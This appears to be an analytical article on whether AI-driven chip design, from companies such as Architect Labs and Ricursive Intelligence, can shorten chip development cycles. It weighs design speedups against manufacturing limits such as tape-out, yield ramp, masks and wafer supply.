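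AI may eventually make very late changes practical. Architect Labs, a start-up, announced in August 2026 that its AI system had designed and verified an AI accelerator called Redwood in under two weeks, from a specification by two human architects. According to a Chinese account of the announcement, the system can produce a new, verified version within 48 hours of a change to the specification. That figure excludes whole-chip runs, which take as long as the design software needs. So far Redwood runs only on an FPGA, which needs no new masks after a change. In a chip meant for manufacture, a late change can disturb timing and wiring throughout the layout. AnySilicon advises teams to value a stable specification above small feature gains once physical design begins.

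A team can also use the time to design more variants. Goldie told Sequoia Capital that AlphaChip could generate many layouts with different trade-offs, each of which would have taken people weeks. Engineers could then compare actual layouts before deciding what they wanted. Manufacturing several variants is much more expensive than designing them, because each needs its own masks and a share of the factory's wafers.

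Savings on design could pay for some of those masks. If a $400 million project spends 50 to 70% of its budget on labour, halving the labour saves $100 to $140 million, enough for three or four N2 mask sets at $30 million each. Huxiu puts the industry's annual labour cost for chip design at over $80 billion and reports that 53% of semiconductor companies struggle to hire engineers who know advanced design software. AI could let those companies take on projects they could not otherwise staff.

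### Design as the bottleneck

Mirhoseini and Goldie, the founders of Ricursive Intelligence, argue that chip design is holding back AI. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Mirhoseini says that AI methods change faster than companies can design chips for them. Much faster design would let engineers develop models and chips together, and the better chips could then help produce better AI. Goldie adds that companies could order custom chips without employing hundreds or thousands of designers. She compares this to how TSMC let companies sell chips without owning a factory.

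Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* shows that the company still holds this view. The company promises on its website to collapse "traditional design timelines", and it has trained its own language model to power its chip-design software. In their interview, the founders concentrate on design and do not discuss the months a chip spends in the factory.

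Those months limit how closely models and chips can develop together. If design fell from 18 months to one but a chip still took 13 months from tape-out to first deployment, as planned for Jalapeño, the whole cycle would drop from 31 months to 14, making it 2.2 times faster. But AI developers would still release several new models between the start of a chip's design and its first use. Ricursive's case for cheaper custom chips is less affected, because it depends more on the cost of design than on the delivery date.

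Others put more weight on what follows tape-out. Burke writes that a chip taped out in nine months takes longer than that to become a product, because validation, the yield ramp, system integration and software still have to follow. AnySilicon similarly warns that schedules often end when the first chips arrive. Burke also doubts that other companies could easily repeat OpenAI's schedule without Broadcom's packaging experience and OpenAI's knowledge of its own models, and suggests watching whether the second chip is faster.

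Wang quantifies the difference with hypothetical scenarios for three kinds of project: a reusable block of design code, a system built on an FPGA, and a qualified chip. With the same speedup at each stage, the block is finished 1.83 times faster in the central scenario, the FPGA system 1.69 times and the chip 1.47 times. In the most optimistic scenario, the figures are 3.00, 2.69 and 2.00. Part of the gap between the block and the chip comes from manufacturing and qualification, which a block of code doesn't need.

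Chen, a senior architect at the chip company Tenstorrent, holds both views. He expects development cycles to fall to about a third of their present length, with many projects taking six to nine months. He also expects this to expose production constraints much sooner, which would make reliable access to manufacturing one of a chip company's main advantages.

### When the argument holds

The argument holds for a chip on a new node if the process yield will still be too low to use when the chip could otherwise have been ready. It also requires that the chip cannot be sold at low yield or work around its defects, and that the manufacturer learns nothing from early versions of the chip that shortens the critical path. A large processor with few spare circuits, made on the first A14 wafers, could meet all these conditions.

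Manufacturing learning cancels part of the time saved by faster design when the process is only slightly late, because the design still saves time until it has to wait for the factory. The same is true if an early test chip removes a learning cycle or if spare cores bring usable yield forward. A company planning a chip should compare its expected tape-out with the date when that particular chip, given its size and spare cores, becomes worth making.

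Manufacturing learning does not cancel faster design on an established node with enough wafers, packaging and memory. There, saving a month on the design's critical path can bring delivery forward by a month. If those supplies are short, faster design may still save little time, but the cause is limited capacity. Learning to make the chip with fewer defects will then help only if wafers are scarce.
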